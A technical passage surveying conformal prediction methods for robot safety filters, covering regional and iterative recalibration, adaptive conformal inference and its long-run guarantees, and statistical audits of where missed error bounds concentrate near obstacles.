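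Tests that varied L_R, a setting of the region-wise controller, give clearer evidence. With L_R = 0, which is ordinary regional calibration, the collision rate was about 3.5%. It fell to 0.3% as L_R increased and the bounds widened. Planning also became more cautious, but the published results do not show how much speed the car lost.

Wang, Feng and colleagues also merged the regions step by step. As more errors from slower driving were mixed into the high-speed data, the high-speed bound shrank and collisions increased. Unlike LUCCa's driving tests, this experiment compares finer and coarser calibration in the same planner, so it is direct evidence that a single bound can cause collisions. It also suggests that the correction for shift was too small in this test, because in theory a larger region has a larger δ, which should have kept the high-speed bound wide enough.

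Wang, Feng and colleagues report coverage only as an 85% figure accompanying a plot of prediction errors during a crossing. They do not report it by distance or for close encounters, and the success rates alone cannot show whether the misses were concentrated in close encounters. Planning took 105 to 117 ms in the tests listed in the table, slightly longer than the 100 ms control period. They consider this fast enough for a high-level planner but not for low-level control.

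### Recalibrating after every change

Regional bounds have to allow for every future controller in advance. An alternative is to collect new data after each change to the controller. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, record interactions under the current controller, recalibrate, update the controller and repeat until the bound stops changing. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods.

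The process settles if L_MPC · L_CP < 1, where L_MPC limits how strongly the agents' paths respond to a change in the bound, and L_CP limits how strongly the bound responds to a change in the paths. This condition rules out the braking car's cycle between 18 and 32 cm. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. But they measure changes in the paths by an average displacement, and the bound depends on the largest errors. If all errors start at zero and 11% of pedestrians then deviate by 1 m, the average displacement is 11 cm, but the 90% bound rises from zero to 1 m, so L_CP is at least nine.

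Even if the process converges, its guarantee applies only to the final controller. Cherenson and Panagou likewise note that convergence of iterative calibration does not ensure coverage after each update.

### Adding a margin for each policy change

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a guarantee for every policy update. Their policy is a fixed sequence of controls that the car carries out many times in one episode. Each run's score is the pedestrian's largest distance from a predicted path, and q is a high quantile of these scores.

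To carry q over to a new policy, they imagine repeating a run with the same random influences but different controls. If the car and the pedestrian both respond gradually, the pedestrian's path changes by at most β times the largest change in the controls. The score increases by no more than that amount, so adding it to q preserves coverage. This is a form of adversarially robust conformal prediction, which normally protects against deliberate changes to the input but here protects against changes caused by the policy update.

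The new policy π(r) depends on its own safety radius r, so the radius has to satisfy

r_new ≥ q + β ‖π(r_new) − π_old‖.

A computer can search for the smallest such radius. There is also a formula for it if the policy changes by at most L_U per metre of radius. With κ = β L_U and q no larger than the old radius, it is

r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ).

A larger κ makes the radius shrink more slowly. In a test with simulated quadcopters, κ was 0.6 and the first radius was 8 m. The errors in the first episode gave q = 1.31 m, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 m. By the fifth update it was about 1.02 m. If q exceeds the old radius, the new radius must be larger than q, and the formula for this case requires κ < 1. The proof that the radius settles requires κ < 1/3, so it does not cover the quadcopter test.

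Once the policy stops changing, the added margin disappears and the radius equals q, whereas the enlargement δ in the region-wise method is permanent. Even then, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a higher quantile than the 90% target so that they can be 95% confident in each calibration. This is about the 94% quantile with 1,000 runs and about the 98.7% quantile with 200.

### A pedestrian pushed aside

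In the main test, a car passes a pedestrian who moves away faster as the car gets closer. The pedestrian's predicted path leaves out this reaction by design. With the robust update, the radius shrank to about 0.78 m, and both coverage of whole runs and the share of safe runs stayed at the 90% target.

When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the added margin, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes. The large initial radius keeps the car far from the pedestrian, who hardly reacts, so the measured errors are small and the next policy uses a small radius. The car then drives much closer, and the pedestrian moves off the predicted path in nearly every run. Two versions that kept their original calibration ended with a radius of about 0.54 m and also covered almost no runs. These misses are not necessarily collisions, because the pedestrian is moving away from the car.

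Coverage of whole runs includes the moment when the agents are closest to each other, and every run in an episode repeats the same planned manoeuvre. But Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do not report coverage by distance, and the result does not extend to other encounters.

The quadcopter test provides no evidence of improved safety, because all the methods avoided every collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, and the policy changes barely affected their paths. The radius came from the largest of five quantiles, one for each of the other quadcopters. This guarantees 90% coverage for each quadcopter but only 50% for all five together, although the measured coverage stayed above 90%.

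### What the sensitivity bound assumes

The constant β can be much larger than necessary. For positions at least 0.8 m apart, the published formula gives a β of about 190 in the car test. Changing the planned speed by 0.1 m/s would then add 19 m to the radius, although the simulated reaction cannot move the pedestrian more than 5 m in the whole run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that β grows rapidly with the length of the plan and suggest estimating it from simulated or recorded responses, but the guarantee then also depends on that estimate.

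The formula also requires each pedestrian to respond gradually. A slight increase in speed might make someone wait instead of crossing, which changes their path by metres. The region-wise method can allow for this if the share of pedestrians who wait changes gradually with speed, because it compares distributions. The iterative method cannot, because it compares the same pedestrian's path under two policies.

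The iterative method also needs an initial radius that is known to be safe, and many runs of each policy. The car test used 1,000 runs per episode, so 20 episodes take 20,000 runs. This is practical in a simulator, but a car in traffic rarely meets the same situation twice and has to adjust its margin using the few errors it has just observed.

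## Filters that recalibrate as they run: averages over time

A robot can measure its latest prediction error almost immediately. The braking car, for example, can compare its predicted position with its actual position a moment later and widen the bound if the prediction missed. Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed this idea in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not. But the guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time, so the misses can still fall in the few seconds when the car is near a wall.

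### One number that moves

Adaptive conformal inference keeps a working miss rate α(t), which usually starts at the tolerated rate α. At each step, the error bound is the 1−α(t) quantile of the recorded errors. Once the outcome is known, the method applies the update

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.009, which widens the next bound, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.001. The two effects balance when one step in ten is a miss.

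If α(t) falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite. An infinite bound can't miss, so α(t) has to rise again. Above 1, the bound is empty and always misses, so α(t) has to fall. It therefore stays between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

number of misses = αT + (α(1) − α(T+1)) / γ.

The last term stays limited however long the robot runs, so the miss rate approaches α. Gibbs and Candès state the finite-time bound as

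|miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1−α(1)} + γ) / (γT).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 91/T, or about 9 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.9 after 10,000. The limit on excess misses is tighter because α(t) starts only 0.1 above zero, so the first 1,000 steps can contain at most 110 misses.

This argument uses only arithmetic and needs no assumptions about where the errors come from, so it covers worn tyres, new kinds of floor, changes in pedestrian behaviour and shifts caused by the controller itself. Offline calibration cannot guarantee this for changes that nobody foresaw.

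Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, with γ = 0.005 and the latest 1,250 trading days as calibration data. During the 2008 financial crisis, a bound with a fixed α failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The adaptive bound's coverage, averaged over 500 days, varied around 90% by no more than chance alone would produce. A financial crisis lasts hundreds of trading days, which gives the method time to adapt, but a hard stop is over in seconds.

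### The bound widens after the stop

Suppose the braking car approaches a wall four times in every 1,000 steps, for ten steps each time, and its quantiles come from a large log with the usual mix of states. The error exceeds the fixed 18 cm bound in only 7.5% of ordinary steps, so during ordinary driving α(t) rises to about 0.125 and the bound narrows to 16 cm.

When the car then speeds towards the wall, this bound fails in 72% of steps. We expect about seven misses in the ten steps, which lower α(t) to about 0.065 and widen the bound to about 20 cm, but 76 cm is needed. The stop is over by then, so the wider bound applies in the middle of the hall, where it makes no difference, and it has mostly narrowed again by the next approach. The overall miss rate is close to 10%, but the near-wall miss rate is about 70%, almost the same as with the fixed bound.

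The long-run guarantee allows this because it counts every step equally. It permits about 100 misses in 1,000 steps, and only 40 of those steps are near the wall. A designer could keep a separate α(t) for the fast near-wall steps, which would limit the misses in the first 40 of them to 14. But the bound would sometimes have to become infinite, and the car would then have to stop.

A larger γ makes the bound react faster to misses. With γ = 0.1, two misses in a row lower α(t) from 0.1 to below zero. But a larger γ also makes the bound react more to random variation in the errors. If all errors come from one distribution, coverage still varies from step to step, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points for γ = 0.01 and about seven for γ = 0.1.

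Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that some of this instability comes from the guarantee itself. Over a million steps, the number of misses from a perfect 90% bound would vary by chance around 100,000, with a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference keeps the total within about 91 of that target, so after a stretch with few misses by chance, it has to narrow a bound that was already right. Gui and colleagues prove that a method can avoid this problem, up to a constant factor, if it lets the total drift from the target in proportion to √T, where T is the number of steps. Their algorithm uses ordinary split conformal prediction and intervenes only when the total is about to leave the permitted range.

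### How long a run of misses can last

If α(t) starts at 0.1, twelve misses in a row bring it below zero. The bound is then infinite for about eight steps, and a filter would switch to its fallback. If α(t) has first risen to 0.4, it takes 45 misses in a row to bring it below zero.

A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 requires 30 fewer misses than the tolerated rate allows, for example 300 steps with no misses or 600 steps with a miss rate of 5%. Chance alone will hardly ever produce this if the current errors resemble the calibration errors. It happens when the current errors are clearly smaller. Gibbs and Candès define an ideal level α*(t), the working miss rate at which the bound would currently miss with probability α, and α(t) tends to move towards it. For normally distributed errors and α = 0.1, it has these values:

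| Size of current errors relative to calibration errors | Ideal level | Misses in a row from that level until the bound is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.10 | 12 |
| Three-quarters | 0.22 | 25 |
| Half | 0.41 | 46 |
| A quarter | 0.68 | 76 |

So a long run of misses becomes possible when the calibration data come from harder driving than the car is doing now, and the easier driving lasts several hundred steps. Using a log recorded in the rain on a dry day would have this effect. The same would happen if the calibration data include many steps close to the walls and the filter keeps the car away from them.

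Computing the quantiles from only recent errors prevents most of the rise in α(t). As old, large errors drop out, the calibration errors become as small as the current ones, and α(t) returns to about 0.1. When danger begins, the bound is still sized for easy driving, but about twelve consecutive misses are then enough to make it infinite.

In practice, not every step will miss, because the bound widens as α(t) falls. The episode therefore lasts longer and contains more misses in total. If α(t) takes 100 steps to fall from 0.41 to zero, 51 of those steps are misses, 41 more than the tolerated rate allows.

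### A filter that adapts its switching threshold

Huriot and colleagues build adaptive conformal inference into a safety filter called ACoFi (Adaptive Conformal Filtering). It works with a learned safety value V for the compressed description y of a camera image. A second function, Q(y,u), predicts the value of taking action u and then acting as safely as possible. In each cycle, the filter does the following:

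1. After an action, it calculates the value that Q should have predicted, R = (1−d)·l(y) + d·min{l(y), V(y⁺)}. Here l(y) is the estimated clearance before the action, y⁺ is the new state, and d is a discount factor of 0.98.
2. It records the score max{Q − R, 0}, which counts only errors that made the action look too safe.
3. It updates α(t) and takes q, the 1−α(t) quantile of all scores so far.
4. It allows the task controller's next action only if Q ≥ q + dε + (1−d)·l, where ε is a small safety margin. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

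If Q overestimates the outcome by no more than q, the safety value after an allowed action is at least ε. Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the next safety value meets or exceeds its predicted lower limit in at least a fraction 1−α of steps.

This guarantee applies to learned safety values, not to collisions. Suppose the network fails to detect a glass door and gives every state in front of it a high value. Each prediction then agrees with the next learned value, so the filter records no misses, and its margin shrinks as the car approaches the glass. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and say that long-term safety also requires errors in the learned value to correspond to changes in actual safety.

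They also conclude that at least 1−α of the steps under the task controller keep the safety value at or above ε. This doesn't follow, because the guarantee averages over all steps, including those under the fallback. In one of their tests with α = 0.2, the task controller acted in about 576 of 1,000 steps. If all 200 permitted misses occurred in those steps, the task controller's miss rate would be about 35%.

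Long runs of misses are possible here too. Huriot and colleagues used a step size of 0.05 in their first set of tests, so five misses in a row lower α(t) from 0.2 to zero and force a switch to the fallback. But ACoFi's margin cannot go below zero, so an α(t) above 1 does not force misses as it does in the original method. If Q is too high in only 5% of steps, α(t) keeps rising and reaches about 4.7 after 600 steps. More than 90 misses in a row could then occur before the margin began to grow. Capping α(t) at 1 would prevent this and preserve the upper limit on the long-run miss rate. Huriot and colleagues plot an example run in which the filter sometimes forced a switch, so α(t) did not stay high throughout.

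One test of ACoFi used a Dubins car, a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The task controller heads for the goal and ignores two obstacles. In three of the four settings, random disturbances changed the car's speed, steering or both. A harder test used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a car has to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The baseline filter switches to the fallback at a fixed threshold. The table gives average steps per run with α = 0.2, over 16 Dubins runs of about 600 steps and 25 Safety Gymnasium runs of 1,000 steps.

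| Test | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed threshold | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, as trained | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 | 435.0 | 424.4 |

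A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is too low, so unsafe steps are not collisions here either. In the Dubins tests, ACoFi used the fallback more often than the baseline, so a higher fixed threshold might have done as well. The Safety Gymnasium result is better evidence that adaptation helps. There, ACoFi used the fallback about as often as the baseline but had only a quarter as many unsafe steps, so it must have switched at better moments. Both filters reduced the number of goals reached per run from 5.92 to about 1.2.

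At most 0.4% of steps were unsafe for the Dubins car and 3.6% in Safety Gymnasium, far below the tolerated 20%. Huriot and colleagues do not report how the misses were distributed over time or how close the car was to an obstacle when they occurred.

### Making dangerous misses count for more

The standard update treats a miss in the middle of the hall like one that ends in a collision. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this severity-blindness. Their method replaces miss(t) in the update with

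loss(t) = miss(t) · (1 + β·c(t)).

The cost c(t) is zero if the robot stays within its permitted states, and otherwise measures the severity of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor β sets how much severity matters. In three of the four test systems, β was 100 and the step size was 0.01. With α = 0.1, a harmless miss still lowers α(t) by 0.009, but a miss with a cost of 0.1 lowers it by 0.109. One such miss takes α(t) from 0.1 to below zero, while the standard update needs twelve misses to do the same. After a miss with the maximum cost of 1, the bound would stay at its upper limit for about 900 steps.

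A planner uses the bound as a margin. It predicts a safety measure, which is negative outside the permitted set, for the next state and accepts only actions for which the prediction is at least as large as the bound. Every violation is then also a miss, because the true measure is below zero and so differs from the prediction by more than the bound. Wu and colleagues use this to show that, in the long run, violations occur in at most a share α of steps and the average cost per step is at most α/β. With α = 0.1 and β = 100, the average cost is at most 0.001.

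The proof assumes that the planner always finds an acceptable action, even when the bound is at its upper limit. Wu and colleagues argue that a recovery manoeuvre such as emergency braking ensures this. But the assumption is hardest to satisfy where the guarantee matters most, because a car already close to a wall may have no action whose predicted clearance exceeds the largest possible error. The margin also applies only to the next step, so it does not stop the car from crossing the safety boundary at high speed. If a collision has become unavoidable and the model predicts it correctly, the loss is zero because there is no miss, and α(t) rises as it would after a safe step.

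In simulations of 10,000 steps, Wu and colleagues gave the planner a task that rewarded leaving the permitted set. For the mountain car, the reward was for high speed, and the results included these (the task score is their task cost with the sign reversed, in thousandths, so higher is better):

| Method | Tolerated rate α | Steps with a violation | Average cost per step | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
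| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | 2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | 1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | 1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | 1.88 |

At the same α, the cost-aware update reduced violations by about three-quarters. When the assumption holds, every violation is a miss, so the update also reduced harmful misses. The remaining violations were only about 18% less severe on average, so most of the benefit came from the drop in their number.

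Much of this improvement seems to come from greater overall caution. The standard update with α = 0.01 had fewer violations, a lower cost and a better task score than the cost-aware update with α = 0.1. These figures come from one random seed, but they suggest that a designer should compare the two methods at equal task performance, not at equal α. Wu and colleagues do not report miss rates by distance from the limit, so we cannot tell whether the bound held more often near the limit or the car went there less.

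The clearest advantage of the cost-aware method is faster recovery. In a selected stretch of its path, a simulated oscillator left the permitted set under both methods after the dynamics changed. It returned after one violation under the cost-aware method, but had ten violations over the same period under the standard one. The cost-aware method did not prevent the first violation because its update can account for severity only after a violation occurs.

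### From a long-run share to a chance at each step

A long-run miss rate of 2% does not imply a 2% chance of a miss at every step. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) relies on that inference in a proof about a filter for robots whose mass, friction and other properties change between runs. The filter fits a model of the robot's motion to recent transitions, samples several actions and predicts the next state for each. It subtracts a margin proportional to an adaptive error bound Γ(t) from the predicted distance to obstacles, then picks one of the actions that still appear safe.

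The theorem assumes that

P(prediction error at step t ≤ Γ(t)) ≥ 1−δ

holds at every step, with δ set to 2% in the experiments. The proof attributes this inequality to adaptive conformal prediction. Kwon and colleagues recognise that successive states are not exchangeable and choose the adaptive method for this reason. But without exchangeability, that method guarantees only the average over time. A bound that fails at every fiftieth step and holds at all the others has a long-run miss rate of 2%, yet at every fiftieth step the chance of a miss is 100%. The inequality is therefore a separate assumption, namely that the bound stays calibrated at each moment. It is plausible when conditions change slowly and α(t) has settled, but not just after the robot has entered a new kind of state. Even where it holds, the 2% is an average over the states the robot might be in at that step, so the miss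 rate in rare near-wall states can still be much higher.

This assumption is stronger than the theorem's conclusion requires. The theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to δ + ε̄(1−δ), where ε̄ is the share of steps in which the filter finds no action that appears safe. If the proof's other assumptions hold, every unsafe step is either one of these or a miss. The long-run guarantee limits the share of misses to δ, so adding the two shares gives a limit of δ + ε̄. For δ = 2% and ε̄ = 5%, this limit is 7% instead of 6.9%. The time average therefore supports a claim about the average number of unsafe steps, but not about the next action.

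Kwon and colleagues trained their policies with physical parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with values as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5, and with more obstacles. Across the simulated tasks, combining the filter with safer training generally gave a good balance between few violations and high rewards, without retraining for the new conditions. Online methods are most useful when conditions change in this way. But the experiments combine several mechanisms, so they do not isolate the effect of the adaptive bound.

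The bound also needs calibration data before it can help. In each run, the robot collects this data for the first 100 steps without using it, so in a run of 1,000 steps the bound offers no protection during the first tenth, when the robot has the least information about its new dynamics.

After that, the filter checks actions only when the robot is near a hazard. In one task, where a simulated car follows a circular path, this happened in about 7% of steps. If the 2% miss rate is an average over all steps, the bound could fail in 27% of the steps in which the filter uses it. Updating α(t) only in those steps would apply the 2% limit where the bound affects the robot's action, but would give the method far fewer errors to learn from.

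## How to find where the missed bounds concentrate

Most tests of safety filters report how often the bound failed or how often the robot became unsafe, but not how close to an obstacle the failures occurred. An engineer can find this out from a log of test drives that records the robot's state, the prediction, the bound and the outcome at every step. The simplest audit sorts the steps into groups and counts the missed bounds in each. If nobody knows which groups matter, a program can search for them. But a search through enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance, so the engineer has to check the result on other drives.

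### Groups chosen in advance

A comparison between groups, or strata, is most trustworthy if the engineer chooses the groups before seeing where the misses are. Four properties are suitable for defining the groups in most safety filters: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the speed, the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) and whether the filter overrode the task controller.

Sorting the missed bounds by a single property can group very different situations together. A car 1.5 m from a wall at 1.5 m/s and a car 15 cm away at 0.15 m/s both have a time to collision of one second. If both brake at 1 m/s², the fast car travels more than a metre before it stops and the slow one about a centimetre. Their stopping points are not equally hard to predict, so the audit should sort by distance and speed together.

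When the filter overrides an action, the robot carries out the fallback instead, so the log can include the prediction error for the fallback but not for the rejected action. Actions that the filter only just allowed are more informative, because a slightly wider bound would have stopped them, and they are worth grouping separately.

The engineer must also be able to assign a step to its group without knowing the outcome. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an interval with exactly the right coverage for normally distributed outcomes. If an auditor puts all the extreme outcomes in one group, coverage in that group can be zero even though the interval is correct. Similarly, a group of stops that hit the wall would contain only misses, however good the car's bound was.

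For a perception bound, it helps to sort the steps by true distance to see where perception fails, and again by estimated distance to see which readings the filter should not trust. A car that is 30 cm from a glass door but measures 3 m counts as near in the first sort and far in the second.

### Auditing the braking car

Suppose an engineer tests the braking car's single 18 cm bound on 5,000 new steps and gets these results:

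| | Steps | Misses | Miss rate | 95% interval if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, near a wall | 200 | 140 | 70% | 63–76% |
| All others | 4,800 | 360 | 7.5% | 6.8–8.3% |
| Total | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 9.2–10.9% |

The last column gives the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion. Its lower limit is the miss rate at which 140 or more misses would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 140 or fewer would have that probability.

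In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) recommend binomial proportion confidence intervals for certifying a failure rate. They say several papers on control systems have used a form of conformal prediction for this purpose, and they warn against it. That method guarantees how often a prediction set contains the next outcome, which it can do by including every possible outcome in the set.

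In the smallest example, the method uses two test cases. If both are unsafe, it predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always correct. Otherwise, it predicts "safe". The theorem guarantees, for instance, that the prediction will be at least 80% reliable with probability at least 4%. If the true failure rate is 30%, the guarantee holds because the method predicts "safe or unsafe" 9% of the time. But whenever it predicts "safe", an engineer who concluded that the failure rate was below 20% would be wrong.

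### Ten steps from one approach

Clopper–Pearson intervals assume independent cases, and the 200 near-wall steps come from only 20 approaches of ten steps each. If the floor is slippery during one approach, the bound may fail in all ten. For m steps per approach and a correlation ρ between the misses of any two of them, the effective number of observations is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 200 steps carry as much information as 200/5.5, or about 36, independent steps. The interval widens to about 53–84%, still far above the intended 10%.

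The engineer can estimate ρ from pairs of steps in the same approach. At a miss rate of 70%, both steps of a pair would miss 49% of the time if they were independent, and 59.5% of the time if ρ were 0.5. But an estimate of ρ from 20 approaches is rough. It is more cautious to count each approach as a single case, which gives an interval of about 46–88% for the miss rate. Successive approaches may also be related, for example if the car made them all on one wet afternoon, in which case there are effectively fewer than 20 independent cases.

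### When no bound has failed

A group with no observed misses can still have a miss rate above zero. To support a miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence, a group needs 29 independent cases without a miss, and to support one below 1% it needs 299. The same counts apply to a bound set at a region's largest calibration error.

These should be separate approaches, because the correlation between misses can't be estimated when there are none. The braking car makes four approaches every 1,000 steps, so collecting 29 takes about 7,000 steps and collecting 299 takes about 75,000.

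The test is also hard to pass. A bound with a true miss rate of 10% has less than a 5% chance of producing no misses in 29 cases, and one with a rate of 1% has about a 75% chance. If the bound is designed to miss 10% of cases, the engineer can at best show that its true rate is not much higher. For example, five misses in 50 independent approaches support a rate below 20%.

### Measuring the gap between groups

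With many groups, a single number for unevenness is convenient. The coverage gap is the average distance between each group's coverage and the target:

CovGap = (1/G) Σ |coverage in group g − (1−α)|,

where G is the number of groups. The braking car's two groups deviate by 60 and 2.5 percentage points, so its gap is about 31 points. If each group counts in proportion to its size, the gap is 4.8 points. The weighted figure describes the average step, but it makes a bound that fails in 70% of the dangerous steps look almost acceptable. The lowest coverage in any group, here 30%, is harder to overlook.

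All these measures depend on the choice of groups. If the engineer has none in mind, a common approach is to cluster similar states. But clustering doesn't use the misses, so it may divide the states by properties unrelated to the error.

Braun and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data. Each case has eight properties between −1 and 1, and only one of them affects the spread of the errors, which is five times as large at either end of its range as in the middle. They tested a single conformal bound and an ideal bound that has exactly 90% coverage in every state, using 1,500 test cases for each:

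| Measure | Single bound | Ideal bound |
|---|---|---|
| True average deviation from 90% | 9.8 points | 0 |
| Coverage gap between clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Classifier test | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

The coverage gap is nearly the same for the two bounds because each cluster contains both large and small errors. Another measure groups cases by the width of their bound, but it can't help an engineer audit a filter with one fixed margin, because the width is the same everywhere.

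### Searching for the worst slab

Worst-slab coverage, which Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi proposed in 2021, does use the misses to find a weak region. A slab contains all states x for which a ≤ v·x ≤ b, where v is a direction and a and b are limits. If v points along the speed axis, the slab is a range of speeds. Other directions combine several properties, such as high speed with a short distance. The search works as follows:

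1. Draw a set of random directions, for example 1,000.
2. Sort the test cases along each direction.
3. Calculate the coverage in every unbroken interval that holds at least a share δ of the cases.
4. Report the lowest coverage found.

A large δ can hide poor coverage in rare states. With δ = 10%, a slab must contain at least 500 of the braking car's 5,000 steps. Even if it includes all 200 near-wall steps, where coverage is 30%, the other 300 raise the slab's coverage to about 67%. A smaller δ avoids this but makes it more likely that a slab's low coverage is due to chance. A slab is a strip across the state space, so it may also be a poor fit for a corner such as "fast and near a wall".

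Braun and colleagues warn that worst-slab coverage exaggerates failures. Suppose 1,000 independent cases fall into 50 groups of 20, and the bound's true coverage is exactly 90% in each group. There is an 89% chance that measured coverage is 75% or lower in at least one group, and a search for the minimum will pick out such a group. The exaggeration grows with the number of properties and shrinks with the number of cases in a slab. In the table above, the search finds only 79.0% coverage for the ideal bound, and in a related test it still showed a false failure with 50,000 cases.

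Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, considered a version that finds the slab on one part of the data and measures its coverage on another. This removes the exaggeration, but the results were often so close to the target that they suspected that splitting the data hid real failures. They found the in-sample version, which uses the same data for both steps, more revealing and relied mainly on it.

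The two papers use worst-slab coverage for different purposes. If the same search is run on the same test data for two bounds, chance lowers both results, so a large difference between them is informative. On a data set of health expenditure, worst-slab coverage was 44% for a bound of constant width and 80% for one that widened with the predicted error, although both had 90% coverage overall. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference. But neither figure reliably estimates coverage in an actual group of patients. To estimate that, the engineer needs data that the search has not used.

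An engineer can also measure the effect of chance directly by distributing the same number of misses at random among the same test states, repeating the search, and doing this a few hundred times. If the real result is lower than 95% of the random ones, the misses are probably not spread evenly. For a robot, the random version has to preserve runs of misses within an approach, or the real pattern will look more unusual than it is.

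### Training a classifier to predict misses

Clusters and slabs are crude ways to predict where a bound will fail. Braun and colleagues use a modern classifier instead. If coverage is 90% in every state, no classifier can do better on new data than predicting a 90% chance that the bound holds, whatever the state. A classifier that beats this constant prediction has therefore found uneven coverage. The test has four steps:

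1. Label each test case 1 if the bound held and 0 if it missed.
2. Divide the cases into five parts.
3. Train a classifier on four parts to predict the label from the state, and apply it to the fifth. Repeat this for each part.
4. Score the predictions against the labels and subtract the score of the constant prediction.

In the version they recommend, when the classifier predicts less than 90% coverage for a case, that case scores 0.9 if the bound missed and −0.1 if it held. When the classifier predicts more than 90%, the case scores −0.9 if the bound missed and 0.1 if it held. The result is the average score over all cases.

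If a classifier picks out exactly the braking car's 200 near-wall steps, these contribute 140 × 0.9 − 60 × 0.1 = 120 to the score. The other 4,800 steps also contribute 120, so the average score is 240/5,000, or 4.8 points, the same as the weighted coverage gap. A classifier that predicts more than 90% everywhere scores zero. Apart from chance variation, the average score is never higher than the true average deviation, so a high value is evidence of a problem, but a low value may only mean that the classifier was too weak to find one.

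In the simulated test, the classifier found 9.1 of the 9.8 points and correctly reported almost nothing for the ideal bound. Braun and colleagues also compared classifiers on eight real data sets, averaging over test sets of different sizes. LightGBM, a fast decision-tree method, reached 69% of the highest value any method found, compared with 34% for clustering. LightGBM took 2.4 seconds per 1,000 cases on an ordinary processor.

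These results do not show that the test would find a small dangerous region. In the simulated data, the single bound covered too little in about 40% of all cases, whereas only about 4% of the braking car's steps are near the wall. The classifier also needs examples of misses to learn from, and 1,500 of the car's steps would include only about six approaches. All steps from one approach should go into the same part in step 2. Otherwise, the classifier can recognise an approach from steps it has already seen, and its accuracy would be weak evidence that it can predict misses in a new approach.

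### How many states, and how badly

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also train a classifier to predict misses, but they use it to estimate coverage for every state. They choose the best of five kinds of classifier, adjust its probabilities to match observed frequencies, and average the results over five random splits of the data. They then calculate the share of states with too little coverage and the average shortfall in those states, which are 4% and 60 points for the braking car. Having both figures is useful for safety because their product, 2.4 points, would be the same if 60% of all states fell short by 4 points, which would be a much less serious problem.

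Their figures come from the predicted probabilities, whereas Braun and colleagues score the predictions against misses that the classifier has not seen. Random errors in the probabilities can therefore suggest uneven coverage where there is none. On nine real data sets, the predicted coverage usually matched the observed coverage to within one percentage point on average. However, a classifier that predicted 90% for every case would also pass this check if overall coverage was 90%.

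Zhou, Zhang and colleagues recommend training the classifier on at least 400 cases, a number from simulations where the task was to rank nine prediction methods by how even their coverage was. Finding a rare region takes more data, because only about 16 of 400 steps by the braking car would be near the wall, and those would come from one or two approaches. The classifier must also be flexible enough to fit the pattern of misses. Logistic regression, which can only separate cases along a straight boundary, ranked the methods badly when the pattern was more complex.

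In their clearest practical example, a model predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour. A bound of constant width had 89.6% coverage overall, but the audit showed that coverage fell below 60% in some rush hours on warm days and was too high at night. The full pattern could not be seen from the hour or the temperature alone, just as the braking car's could not be seen from speed alone. Based on this finding, they tried a bound based on predicted quantiles, which had more even coverage and was a third narrower on average.

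### Confirming a suspicious region

A search by slab or classifier only suggests where misses may concentrate, so the miss rate there has to be estimated on other data. The engineer can divide the test drives in two, search one half, define the suspicious region exactly, and count its misses in the other half. With a classifier, the region might be all states with a predicted coverage below 70%. Each drive, or at least each approach, should stay entirely in one half, because neighbouring steps in different halves would make the region too easy to confirm.

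Using some of the data for the search makes the estimated miss rate less precise. If half of the braking car's 20 approaches go to the search, the other ten contain 100 steps, which carry about as much information as 18 independent steps. If 70 of the 100 steps are misses, the confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 45–89%. Ten approaches are enough to confirm a failure this large, but probably not to detect a miss rate of 20% instead of 10%.

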